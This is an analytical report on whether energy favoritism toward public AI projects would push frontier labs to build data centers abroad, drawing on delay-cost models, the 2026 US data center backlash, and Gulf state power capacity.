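# Building AI Data Centers Abroad When Power and Land Are Denied at Home

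## Why an AI company would look abroad for power

Energy favoritism is a government policy of giving a public AI project priority over private companies for electricity, building sites and permits. A public AI project is an AI development program that one or more governments run or control. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have the most to lose. They train AI models that are among the most capable, which takes enormous amounts of power.

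A lab stuck behind a public project in the queue for power can wait, find power elsewhere in the same country (in a friendlier state or from its own generators), or build in another country, where a different government decides who gets electricity. If building abroad is easy, favoring public projects at home mostly pushes private AI development out of the country, further from the government that wanted to get ahead of it. The policy slows labs down if moving is hard.

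In May 2025, Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda of RAND, a US policy research institute, warned in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* that countries better able to supply electricity might attract US companies to relocate their training, inference and research. They pointed to how slowly the US builds. Since 2010, China had added about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year and the US about one. China finished a 1,287-mile transmission line in under three years, while a 732-mile line from Wyoming to the Southwest took more than 15 years to go from proposal to groundbreaking. Such delays give a company reason to be impatient, but a US lab could hardly move its training to China, so relocation depends on how fast friendlier countries can build, and on what terms.

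### What can move and what goes with it

Training is the computing that creates a model. A very large number of chips process text and practice problems, and after each batch they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference is the computing that runs the model for its users. When someone types a question, chips somewhere use the weights to produce an answer.

It makes little technical difference whether an AI model is trained in Ohio or in Norway. Engineers send in data and code, the run takes weeks or months, and no user is waiting for a response. But the chips exchange updates constantly during training, so a lab wants them on one site, or on a few sites with very fast links between them, and that requires a large block of power in one place. Inference can be split more easily among smaller sites, but the answers have to travel to users. In *Data center diaspora*,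 Sunnucks quotes Thomas Anglero, who runs a Norwegian AI firm, as arguing that US labs need data centers inside the US to serve US users because of latency (the delay while signals travel).

The delay is probably smaller than Anglero suggests. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between New York and Dubai, about 11,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 0.11 seconds. That would hurt the performance of a voice assistant, but a person who has asked an AI agent to spend an hour on a programming task wouldn't notice. Some inference could therefore move abroad too, although training is the more natural candidate. Stanislav Kazanov of the software consultancy Innowise similarly said in Sunnucks's article that he expects inference for American users to stay near them and training to be more likely to move, possibly to Malaysia, India, Canada or Mexico.

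Most of the computing at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, seems to go to work other than serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* draws on the company's accounts and reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of that, down from as much as 44 percent a year earlier. Free access to Claude took up to $640 million more, about 7 percent. That leaves roughly 66 percent or more for training, research and internal use. Not all of that share was training, since internal use includes inference for Anthropic's own staff running Claude. Anthropic also runs all its computing as a single pool and can shift chips between jobs. It would lose some of that flexibility if the training chips were on another continent.

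Training abroad puts a lab's most valuable property in another country. During a run, the chips hold the current weights, and the system regularly saves copies so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The site therefore holds the company's newest model before its public release, along with much of the code that produced it, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. An inference site also needs weights to run a model, but they are usually those of a model already on sale, which the lab may replace within months. If a lab trains overseas and keeps inference at home, the weights that a thief or the host government would most want to copy are at the foreign site.

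### How much power a training site takes

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount the site uses over time. A one-gigawatt site running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. The difference matters to a lab looking for a host country, because a country can have plenty of spare energy over a year and still be unable to deliver another gigawatt to a particular substation.

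Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, in RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (January 2025), projected that a single training run could need 1 GW at one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if training computation kept growing at the same rate. The 1 GW level appears to have come early. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, expected in late 2025 that several sites would reach a gigawatt during 2026. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, describes protests against a much larger proposal, Stratos, a campus of about 40,000 acres in Utah that could draw 9 GW. The site does not exist and the 9 GW figure is speculative, but running at that power for a year would use about 79 TWh.

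Sizes like these limit which countries can be hosts. A lab that wants to move frontier training abroad needs a reactor's worth of electricity or more, continuously and soon. For comparison, Business Report's *The data center crunch is pushing AI companies to look abroad* describes a 250-megawatt Saudi deal that roughly triples the data center capacity of the US startup Together AI.

### The American siting backlash of 2026

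The closest real case of labs running short of places to build is in the United States, where local opposition is the cause. A May 2026 Gallup survey, cited in Mint's *Anthropic IPO faces AI, data centre backlash*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, nearly half of them strongly. Candidates of both parties took up the issue, and by August they had spent more than $35 million on campaign advertisements against data centers, according to a CNN count in Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. New York State paused its permits for new large facilities.

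On November 3, voters favored data center restrictions in 40 of 41 local contests, according to a tally by Ballotpedia, a reference site on US elections, cited in Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Five of the measures were full bans, 12 were partial bans, and three, all in Maine, were six-month moratoriums. Others changed zoning or gave residents more say. Grove City, Ohio, now requires approval for any development above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A gigawatt site would exceed that power threshold fifty times over. Opponents in these places had already organized well enough to get a measure onto the ballot, so the tally is a poor guide to the rest of the country, and Gallup's figure is a better one.

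The state elections may matter more than the local votes. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, and GLJ Research estimates that the state could account for about a quarter of the US data center capacity expected by 2030. Scott (2026) reports in *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* that the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia have each called for a moratorium on new data centers. As of early December, none of the three has taken office, and Texas has no statewide moratorium.

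Two estimates of the damage from moratoriums both look like upper limits. Goldman Sachs, in an analysis that Sunnucks cites, found that moratoriums could delay as many as 45 percent of planned US data centers, though delayed data centers may still open. Kazanov, using data from the research firm Modo Energy, put 26 percent of a 633 GW pipeline, or about 165 GW, in states where the new governor plans an immediate halt. But the United States uses a little under 500 GW of electricity on average, so developers will never build most of that pipeline, whatever the governors do.

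Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, reports that in September the cloud company Oracle invoked force majeure over a New Mexico campus intended to supply OpenAI, after opposition from environmental groups and regulatory setbacks complicated its search for power. Force majeure is a contract clause that excuses a party for events beyond its control.

Anthropic has given the clearest sign that a frontier lab connects this backlash with building abroad. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the company's statement there that opposition to data centers has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions". Anthropic added that its visibility could draw particular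 attention to projects associated with it. Most of its data centers are in the US, which exposes it to moratoriums, rule changes and power failures there. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, drawing on Dow Jones, reports that the company is expanding its international network of data centers to depend less on the United States. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it wants to "reduce concentration risks".

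SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu* notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions New York's pause on permits and Texas's authority to curtail or disconnect large electricity users in an emergency. In November 2025, Anthropic had announced a $50 billion building program in those two states.

In its prospectus, Anthropic, a leading AI lab, lists restrictions at home as a risk and foreign capacity as part of its response. This carries some weight because a company is legally accountable for what it tells investors. But the risk section runs to about 94 pages, and companies write such sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The sentence about foreign sites also doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular country or number of gigawatts.

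Meanwhile, construction continues in the United States. Anthropic's best-known projects are there, and by November 10 the company had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of its planned facilities will burn natural gas on site. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that some of the company's power and data center contracts run for 20 years. Kazanov expects companies to try more accommodating states, federal land and campuses with their own generators before they send work abroad. Even Google's new Malaysian investment, which its parent company announced the day after the elections, must have been in preparation long before the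 results were known.

### How favoritism would differ

The backlash is an imperfect stand-in for energy favoritism because it burdens everyone who wants to build and wasn't designed to help a public project. When all the labs slow down together, a lab that stays in the country loses time but keeps its place among its domestic rivals. Under favoritism, the public project would move ahead while the private labs stood still, which would very likely make leaving more attractive.

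A national priority rule would also be harder to avoid by moving within the country. Individual towns and states imposed the restrictions of 2026, so a developer banned in one place could try another, but a national rule would apply in every state. On-site generators might still help, but only if the government's priority did not extend to gas pipelines, turbines and building permits. A national rule could also cause longer delays. A company can plan around the end date of a six-month moratorium in Maine, but a public AI project could stay first in the queue for years.

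Voters in Grove City can keep a data center out of their city, but they have no say over whether its owner builds in Abu Dhabi. A national government does, because it can refuse permission to export the chips. Under favoritism, labs may therefore want to leave more than the American experience suggests but be less free to do so.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally ranked a public AI project above private labs for electricity. The most relevant US federal step on grid access treats large users as a class and does not prioritize any public project. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other big consumers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

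Governments with more control over their economies could do it faster. Kalra and colleagues describe how Beijing ordered long-distance power lines from its western provinces and made the eastern ones take the electricity regardless of the local price. Saudi Arabia kept paying for Neom, its planned desert city, while private investors held back. Neither case involved a public AI project displacing private labs. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, is seeking foreign AI firms as customers.

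## When building abroad pays: the cost of delay

Whether a lab should accept an offer like Humain's depends mostly on how long it would otherwise wait for power and what the wait would cost. The most detailed public estimate comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

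### Inside the Carnegie model

The imaginary site is new, runs Nvidia's GB200 chips and belongs to a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company such as Google or Microsoft. For each country, the model adds up the cost of chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes. The owner earns revenue by renting out the chips, at first for $10 per chip-hour and 70 percent of the time. That brings in nearly $200 million a month once the site is full. Rents fall as newer chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. If a lab uses the chips itself, the revenue figures represent the rent it would otherwise have paid.

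The cash flows run for twelve years. The model adds a terminal value, an estimate of what the business is worth at the end, set at eight times average annual operating profit. It then discounts everything at 6 percent a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less. The total is the site's life cycle value, which is what remains for the owner after paying for the building and the chips. In the United States, it is about $10 billion.

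The $10 billion is a rough estimate and is less useful than the differences between scenarios. Eight years of profit, discounted over twelve years at 6 percent, is worth about four years of profit today, so much of the total depends on a guess about the late 2030s.

Time to power, in this model, is the time from a data center's approval to its first working chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years. Each figure averages the times for two routes. The owner can wait for a grid connection, or start with behind-the-meter power (electricity generated on site for the data center's own use), usually from gas turbines, and switch to the grid later. In the United States, the first route takes 30 months and the second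 takes 18. All sites then need another year to reach full capacity.

The table shows how much value the US site loses when one assumption changes.

| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
| Delay of one year | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Delay of six months | 353 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| Delay of three months | 178 |
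| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | 172 |

A one-year delay therefore costs about 5.4 percent of the site's value, more than the site would lose if the price of electricity doubled. Two six-month delays would cost $706 million, but a single one-year delay costs $543 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that their model discounts by whole years, so one extra month of delay can push a multibillion-dollar chip purchase into the next year and make the delay look cheaper. A one-year delay probably costs between $550 million and $700 million.

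### Why delay costs so much

Electricity costs less than 5 percent of the US site's revenue under the model's main assumptions. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the upfront cost, and they cost about the same in Texas as in Finland. Cheaper land or labor can reduce only the remaining 20 to 30 percent, while a delay postpones all of the revenue.

A delay also postpones most of the spending, because the chips usually arrive near the end of construction. In the model, a delay mostly moves the whole project into the future. Postponing $10 billion by one year at a 6 percent discount rate costs $10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06), or about $566 million, which is close to the $543 million in the table. So the main finding follows almost directly from the choice of discount rate.

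A 6 percent discount rate is reasonable for a company like Google, which can pay for data centers out of its profits, but it is probably too low for a frontier lab. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a lab with earlier access to computing can train better models, win more customers and use those models to build the next ones. The rental price of a chip doesn't reflect these benefits. A lab that discounted the future at 20 percent a year because its rivals were gaining on it would lose about 17 percent of the site's value by waiting a year.

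The cost also rises if the lab has already bought its chips. Leaving a full 100-megawatt site's chips idle for a year forgoes up to $2.4 billion in rent, more than four times the model's figure for a one-year delay. A government that announced energy favoritism well in advance would therefore harm private labs much less than one that imposed it while their chips were on the way.

### How the ranking changes

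The UAE ranks first in the model, with a site there worth 3.5 percent more than the same site in the United States. The United States ranks second, followed by Finland, Canada and India. A one-year delay would drop the US project to fifth because the values are so close. Finland, Canada and India must all be within about 5.4 percent of the US figure. If the US project took nine months less, it would overtake the UAE.

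Speed explains only part of the UAE's 3.5 percent lead. Three months are worth 1.8 percent of the site's value, so a two-month head start accounts for perhaps a third of the lead. The rest presumably comes from taxes and other costs. But GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, finds in *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* that a 100-megawatt site costs about as much to build and run in the UAE as in the United States, where energy is cheaper. GovAI suggests that American companies might be interested in the UAE for other reasons, including subsidies, business opportunities and a wish to hedge against delays at home.

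Neither comparison includes the risk of war. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' scenario of a prolonged Gulf conflict, the UAE drops to sixth.

### When a lab should leave

A lab gains by leaving if the value of the time it saves exceeds the extra cost of building abroad plus the expected loss from seizure, attack or a revoked export license (government permission to send the chips abroad). As a formula, leave if

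T > C + p × L

where T is the value of the time saved, C is the extra cost abroad, p is the chance of a disaster over the site's life, and L is the amount the lab would lose in one.

Building abroad usually saves less time than the delay at home adds. If favoritism stretches a new US project from 24 months to 36, moving it to the UAE would save 14 months, moving it to the United Kingdom would save two, and moving it to Germany would add six. A lab already a year into construction at home would have 24 months left even with the delay, so starting again in the UAE would save it only two months.

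If building abroad saves a lab exactly one year at no extra cost, T is $543 million. If L is the site's full value of $10 billion, a 5.4 percent chance of losing it all cancels the gain. Spread evenly over twelve years, that risk is just under half a percent a year.

But $10 billion is too low for L, because it is the value left after subtracting the cost of the building and the chips. A lab that loses its site soon after opening loses that value plus the money it has already spent, probably around $4 billion. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of buildings, cooling and electrical systems at about $9.60 per watt in well-chosen locations, or $960 million for 100 megawatts. If this is 20 to 30 percent of the total, the whole site costs between $3.2 billion and $4.8 billion. With L at $14 billion, the break-even risk falls to 3.9 percent. It falls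 to 1.5 percent if building abroad also costs $338 million more, the value of a typical package of US state tax incentives.

The risk a lab can accept depends heavily on whether it can get its chips back. A government may let the owner ship them out if it withdraws a permit, but presumably not if it seizes the site. Suppose the lab recovers the chips, spends $1 billion on a new building elsewhere and has them running again after a year. It loses about $3.4 billion, including the $2.4 billion in rent. In that case, it can accept a 16 percent chance of having to leave.

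The answer changes far more if the home government refuses power outright. Waiting is then worth nothing, so the lab is choosing between a risky site and no site. Building abroad is the better choice unless the chance of losing everything is above 71 percent.

| Situation at home | What the lab loses in a disaster abroad | Break-even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Moving saves one year | Site value only ($10 billion) | 5.4% |
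| Moving saves one year | Site value and money spent ($14 billion) | 3.9% |
| Moving saves one year | New building and a year's rent ($3.4 billion) | 16% |
| Moving saves five years | Site value and money spent ($14 billion) | 18% |
| No power at all | Site value and money spent ($14 billion) | 71% |

These chances cover the whole life of the site and assume the disaster comes early. A lab that loses its site in the tenth year has already earned back its investment, so it could accept a higher risk than the table shows.

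I don't expect anyone to know whether the chance of losing a data center in a particular country is 2 percent or 8 percent, but if the delay at home is one year, that difference determines whether building abroad pays.

It hardly matters when the refusal is outright, and a lab with no other options would be better off accepting risks that would normally rule a country out. The 71 percent is still an upper limit, because a real lab could usually rent some computing capacity from another company at home.

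Labs often rent their data centers, which lowers L because the landlord bears part of the loss, although it will charge for the risk. But L excludes the model weights. If a thief or a host government copied them, the lab could lose more than the building and chips are worth together.

### How far to trust the numbers

A 100-megawatt site was among the largest in mid-2024, but by March 2026 the largest cluster was about ten times that size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the difference in size matters little for the finances, since most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips. If the cost of delay scales the same way, a one-year delay to a gigawatt site would cost around $5.4 billion.

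Construction time may not scale so neatly. On-site turbines work well for a few hundred megawatts but become difficult at a gigawatt, and the turbine maker GE Vernova is sold out through 2028. A lab that needs a gigawatt may have to rely on grid power, which takes longer. Still, the US estimate draws on 20 American projects tracked by Epoch AI, most of them far larger than 100 megawatts. These projects averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each average to be cautious.

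The evidence for other countries is thinner, and GovAI describes its confidence in it as moderate to low. The 22-month figure for the UAE depends largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. Epoch AI expects the project's first 1.4 gigawatts by January 2028. When GovAI made its comparison, nobody had completed a data center of 100 megawatts or more in the country. The UAE's two-month lead over the United States is well within the margin of error.

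Leaving out early permitting is a more serious problem for a lab facing energy favoritism. The model counts time only after a developer has its main permits and knows where its power will come from. Phillips-Robins and colleagues exclude the earlier stages because the data are mostly private and specialist firms often prepare sites in advance. But a moratorium, or a place in the queue behind a public project, would delay a lab before that point. The early stages can also be slow abroad. The British company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data center there, while the model's figure for a grid-connected site in India is 39 months.

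The model also assumes that a chip earns the same everywhere. Cloud prices in most of the ten countries are within 10 percent of one another, but small differences matter. A 5 percent increase in revenue raises the site's value by 8.5 percent, so about 3 percent more revenue would make up for a year's delay. The assumption is a bigger problem for inference than for training, where the lab is its own customer. Taxes could also change the ranking of countries. The main results leave out India's planned 20-year tax holiday for foreign-owned data centers, which could save an eligible site more than half a billion dollars and might lift India above the United States.

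### OpenAI's pause in Britain

The price of electricity can affect where companies build, even when speed matters. On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its plan for data centers in Britain, apparently over energy costs. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

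A threefold difference in electricity prices can decide where a lab builds, though a difference of 20 or 30 percent rarely would. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. In the Carnegie model, each extra 100 percent on the US price adds $441 million, so a threefold price would add about $880 million, as much as an 18-month delay. Britain is also ten months slower than the United States.

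It is unclear how much the price of energy mattered. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, and Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* adds that it wasn't planning to expand its main Texas site either. The complaint about regulation was partly about copyright. Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs* reports that the British government had recently withdrawn a proposal to let AI developers use copyrighted material unless the owners opted out. Verdict also reports that OpenAI had never gone through with leasing the first 8,000 chips.

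*OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a newspaper investigation that found OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project, which makes its original commitment look even weaker. Because a company loses little by pausing a project it has barely started, the pause is poor evidence that price matters more to labs than speed, though it is decent evidence that expensive power deters them.

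Six months later, Microsoft pulled out of another British project, in Loughton, northeast of London. It had agreed to take 50 megawatts there from Nscale, a British data center company that was also OpenAI's partner in Stargate UK. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the site was due to open in early 2027, but the grid could not supply it until the 2030s. Microsoft said only that the decision concerned a single site, and Hindustan Times' *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK* notes that the first press report gave no reason. Delay is still the obvious explanation. At a 6 percent discount rate, a five-year wait reduces a project's value by about a quarter, and few customers can wait that long for computing.

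Loughton is one of many sites in the same position. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages* cites a count of 315 British data center projects waiting for grid connections. Together they would need 73 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand of about 45. Developers will never build many of them, but a lab leaving the United States to avoid a grid queue would gain nothing by joining this one.

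### Moving the computing instead of the electricity

The Carnegie model compares countries one at a time. Qu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, asked where the world's new data centers would go if companies could build them wherever power was available and send the work there over fiber-optic cables. They divided the world into more than 4,000 regions and estimated construction costs in each from its power grid, gas pipelines, water, land and internet links. They then used an optimization program to place the data centers the world will need by 2030 at the lowest total cost, including a penalty for any without power. They ran it for 36 scenarios, combining four rates of data center growth with nine climate policies.

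If countries only expand their own energy systems, 10 to 15 percent of data center capacity will still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Letting data centers move abroad would bring more than 95 percent of that delayed capacity online. The United States would be the largest source, with 45 to 47 percent of the capacity that moved. Canada would take in 47 percent of the total if growth were slow but only 29 percent if it were fast, because the best sites would fill up. The Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula would be the other main destinations.

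Moving cut construction costs by 44 to 47 percent and energy costs by 17 to 20 percent. With slow growth, for example, construction costs fell from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt, saving $810 million on a 100-megawatt site. This saving looks larger than the cost of a year's delay in the Carnegie model, but the figure needs two corrections.

First, the estimate by Qu and colleagues leaves out servers and chips, which cost about the same everywhere. Including them reduces the saving to between 14 and 20 percent of the upfront cost. Second, the estimate compares building abroad with a site at home that generates its own power, including the land and equipment this requires. The Carnegie site uses turbines only until the grid connection arrives, and doubling the turbines' price lowers the site's value by only $168 million. A lab that can use temporary turbines at home would therefore save much less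 by moving than Qu and colleagues estimate.

The study's distance limits are probably too strict for training. It allows only a quarter of AI work to move anywhere in the world. Most of the rest must stay within a delay of 100 milliseconds, or about 7,900 kilometers by its formula, which is enough to serve New York from Norway but not from Dubai. Training runs have no such limit, so a frontier lab could move a larger share of its computing than the study assumes.

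The model's omission of legal restrictions is a much bigger gap. Qu and colleagues partly account for political risk by assigning a higher cost of capital to risky countries and excluding places where investors might not recover their money. But they acknowledge that they leave out energy security and data security, and that the savings depend on governments removing barriers to data flows and foreign data centers. Their model also omits export licenses. As a result, it places some of the relocated capacity in China, where the grid has plenty of room, although no American lab could expect permission to send its best chips there.

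## The Gulf states: fast power, state partners and war risk

An American lab can expect permission to use its best chips in parts of the Gulf, at least for now, which makes the region a more realistic destination than China. The Gulf is also unusual because the host government controls the electricity, the land and often the data center company, and because Iran attacked data centers there in March 2026.

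### How a Gulf government delivers a site

A big grid connection in the United States can involve several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. In the UAE, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain, officials can direct the state-owned utilities to give AI infrastructure priority. This resembles energy favoritism, except that it can also favor foreign labs. A lab that had lost its place in the queue at home would rely on a similar policy abroad, and it would keep its new place only as long as the host government wanted.

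In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The consultant Andrea Zanon argues in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that competitors will find this coordination harder to copy than the cheap energy. Two of the companies, Taqa and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company, are building a 1 GW gas-fired plant specifically for data centers at Al Dhafra, near Abu Dhabi. Its financing totals $980 million, about 3 percent of what a data center of the same size costs. A second project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. It costs $6.1 billion, about six times as much as the gas plant, but burns no fuel.

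Gulf governments also provide capital. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain. Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, MGX, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM. Local opposition is a minor obstacle because Gulf governments can override it, and residents near the sites have nothing like Grove City's ballot measure. Developers get approvals quickly, where they need them at all.

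The early results look fast. Khazna builds data centers for the Emirati AI company G42. Its commercial chief, Greg Jasmin, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt halls within about 12 months of the project's announcement. But Jasmin's job is to sell that capacity, and an enclosed hall is not yet a working one. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running after 13 months, so the best American projects are at least as quick. The Gulf's advantage is that a government can promise such speed to a favored customer, while an American developer has to find a state and a utility willing to provide it.

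Central control also limits a customer's choice of power. Zanon notes that the UAE doesn't let companies sign their own contracts with renewable power producers. A lab there would buy what the state utility offered, which could be awkward if it had promised its investors clean energy.

### What the Gulf has built so far

Most of the Gulf's announced capacity has not been built yet. EnterpriseAM, citing the property firm JLL, reports that the whole Middle East has roughly 1 GW of data centers in operation, 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW in planning. The region's existing data centers therefore use about as much power in total as one frontier training site.

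| Project | Status in late 2026 | Builder or owner of the site | Known or stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Due by the end of 2026 | G42, through Khazna | Serving users |
| Stargate UAE, other 800 MW | Later part of the first phase | G42, through Khazna | Serving users |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus, 4 GW | On paper | G42 leads the project | Undecided |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Running and expanding | Unclear | Cloud and AI services |
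| Humain's first clusters | Running | Humain | Saudi government and business customers |
| Humain's block for a US client, 50 MW | Planned for June 2027 | Unclear | "Advanced AI workloads" |
| Oxagon, first 100 MW | Under construction, due in late 2027 or 2028 | DataVolt | Up to half for the cloud company Nebius |

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for 5 GW of data centers in Abu Dhabi. Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first advanced chips had arrived.

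OpenAI has committed less to the UAE campus than the name Stargate suggests. It was expected to take 20 percent of the campus, or 1 GW, but by September it had still not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. A month earlier, it had leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

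In early November, OpenAI signed several more agreements in Abu Dhabi. According to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026), they cover energy, investment and public services, so they are mainly deals to put OpenAI's products to use. The company's interest in the Gulf predates the American siting backlash. Its regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, told WAM, the UAE's state news agency, that talks began in 2023 and dealt with whether there would be enough chips and energy (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026).

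Public descriptions of Stargate UAE are about inference. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Al Otaiba said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) that the campus could serve about half the world's population. No lab appears to have announced that it will train a frontier model there. The same chips could be used for training, so whether that happens depends on the lab, its home government and the terms of a lease. The lease would also have to settle who owns the chips and who controls the models that run on them, and the partners don't seem to have published terms on either point.

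Microsoft has a longer record in the country. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a column promoting a local business zone, puts Microsoft's UAE investment at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, including $7.9 billion from the start of 2026. The total covers both cloud and AI infrastructure, so it is a poor measure of how much training the sites could do. Microsoft rents computing to customers in every region where it operates, and will probably use most of this capacity for that.

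Humain's first clusters serve Saudi customers. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes a cloud service on Nvidia chips for government agencies and businesses, and a plan for the software company Adobe to label data on Qualcomm chips. A third cluster, with AMD chips and Cisco networking, is running. Humain, AMD and Cisco plan up to 1 GW by 2030, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

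Foreign customers are starting to appear. In October, Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts of this will go to an unnamed American client, subject to final agreements. That client might train models there, but 50 megawatts is a twentieth of what a frontier training run needs.

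Nebius, which rents AI computing to other companies, has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial zone in Neom. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) says DataVolt, a digital infrastructure firm, will own and operate the site, with capacity arriving from late 2027. Neom's announcement, covered in CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center*, gives 2028. A lab training there would probably own its model, rent its chips from Nebius, and depend on Humain and DataVolt for the building and power. The Nebius and American client's blocks add up to 100 megawatts, about 6 percent of the 1.7 gigawatts Humain wants in 2027.

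### How much electricity the Gulf can spare

A 5 GW campus running at 90 percent of full power would use about 39 TWh a year (5 × 0.9 × 8.76). It would draw mainly on the UAE's grid, where it would equal 23 percent of the roughly 173 TWh the country used in 2025. All the data centers now in the UAE use about 3 TWh a year. The six Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain) generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, so the campus would use about 5 percent of their combined output.

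Building the campus therefore means expanding a national power system by almost a quarter. The gas plant at Al Dhafra covers 1 GW of the campus's demand. The solar and battery project could cover another 1 GW, although the utility may want that power for other customers. The remaining 3 GW would have to come from other new plants or from a share of existing ones, such as the nuclear station at Barakah.

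Summer makes the problem harder. 173 TWh a year is an average demand of about 20 GW, but air conditioning pushes demand far higher on August afternoons, and it falls in winter. A data center uses nearly the same amount of power all year. Existing plants could supply much of that power in January but little of it in August, when the data center's own cooling also uses the most. The country has to build enough capacity for the week of highest demand, even if some plants then stand idle for months.

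A lab could reduce the need for new power plants by agreeing to pause computing on the hottest days, which is easier for training than for inference. Pausing for 200 hours a year would reduce its running time by 2.3 percent. If revenue fell by the same share, the site would lose about 4 percent of its value under the Carnegie model. An eight-month delay would lose roughly as much, so the agreement would be worthwhile if it brought power more than eight months sooner.

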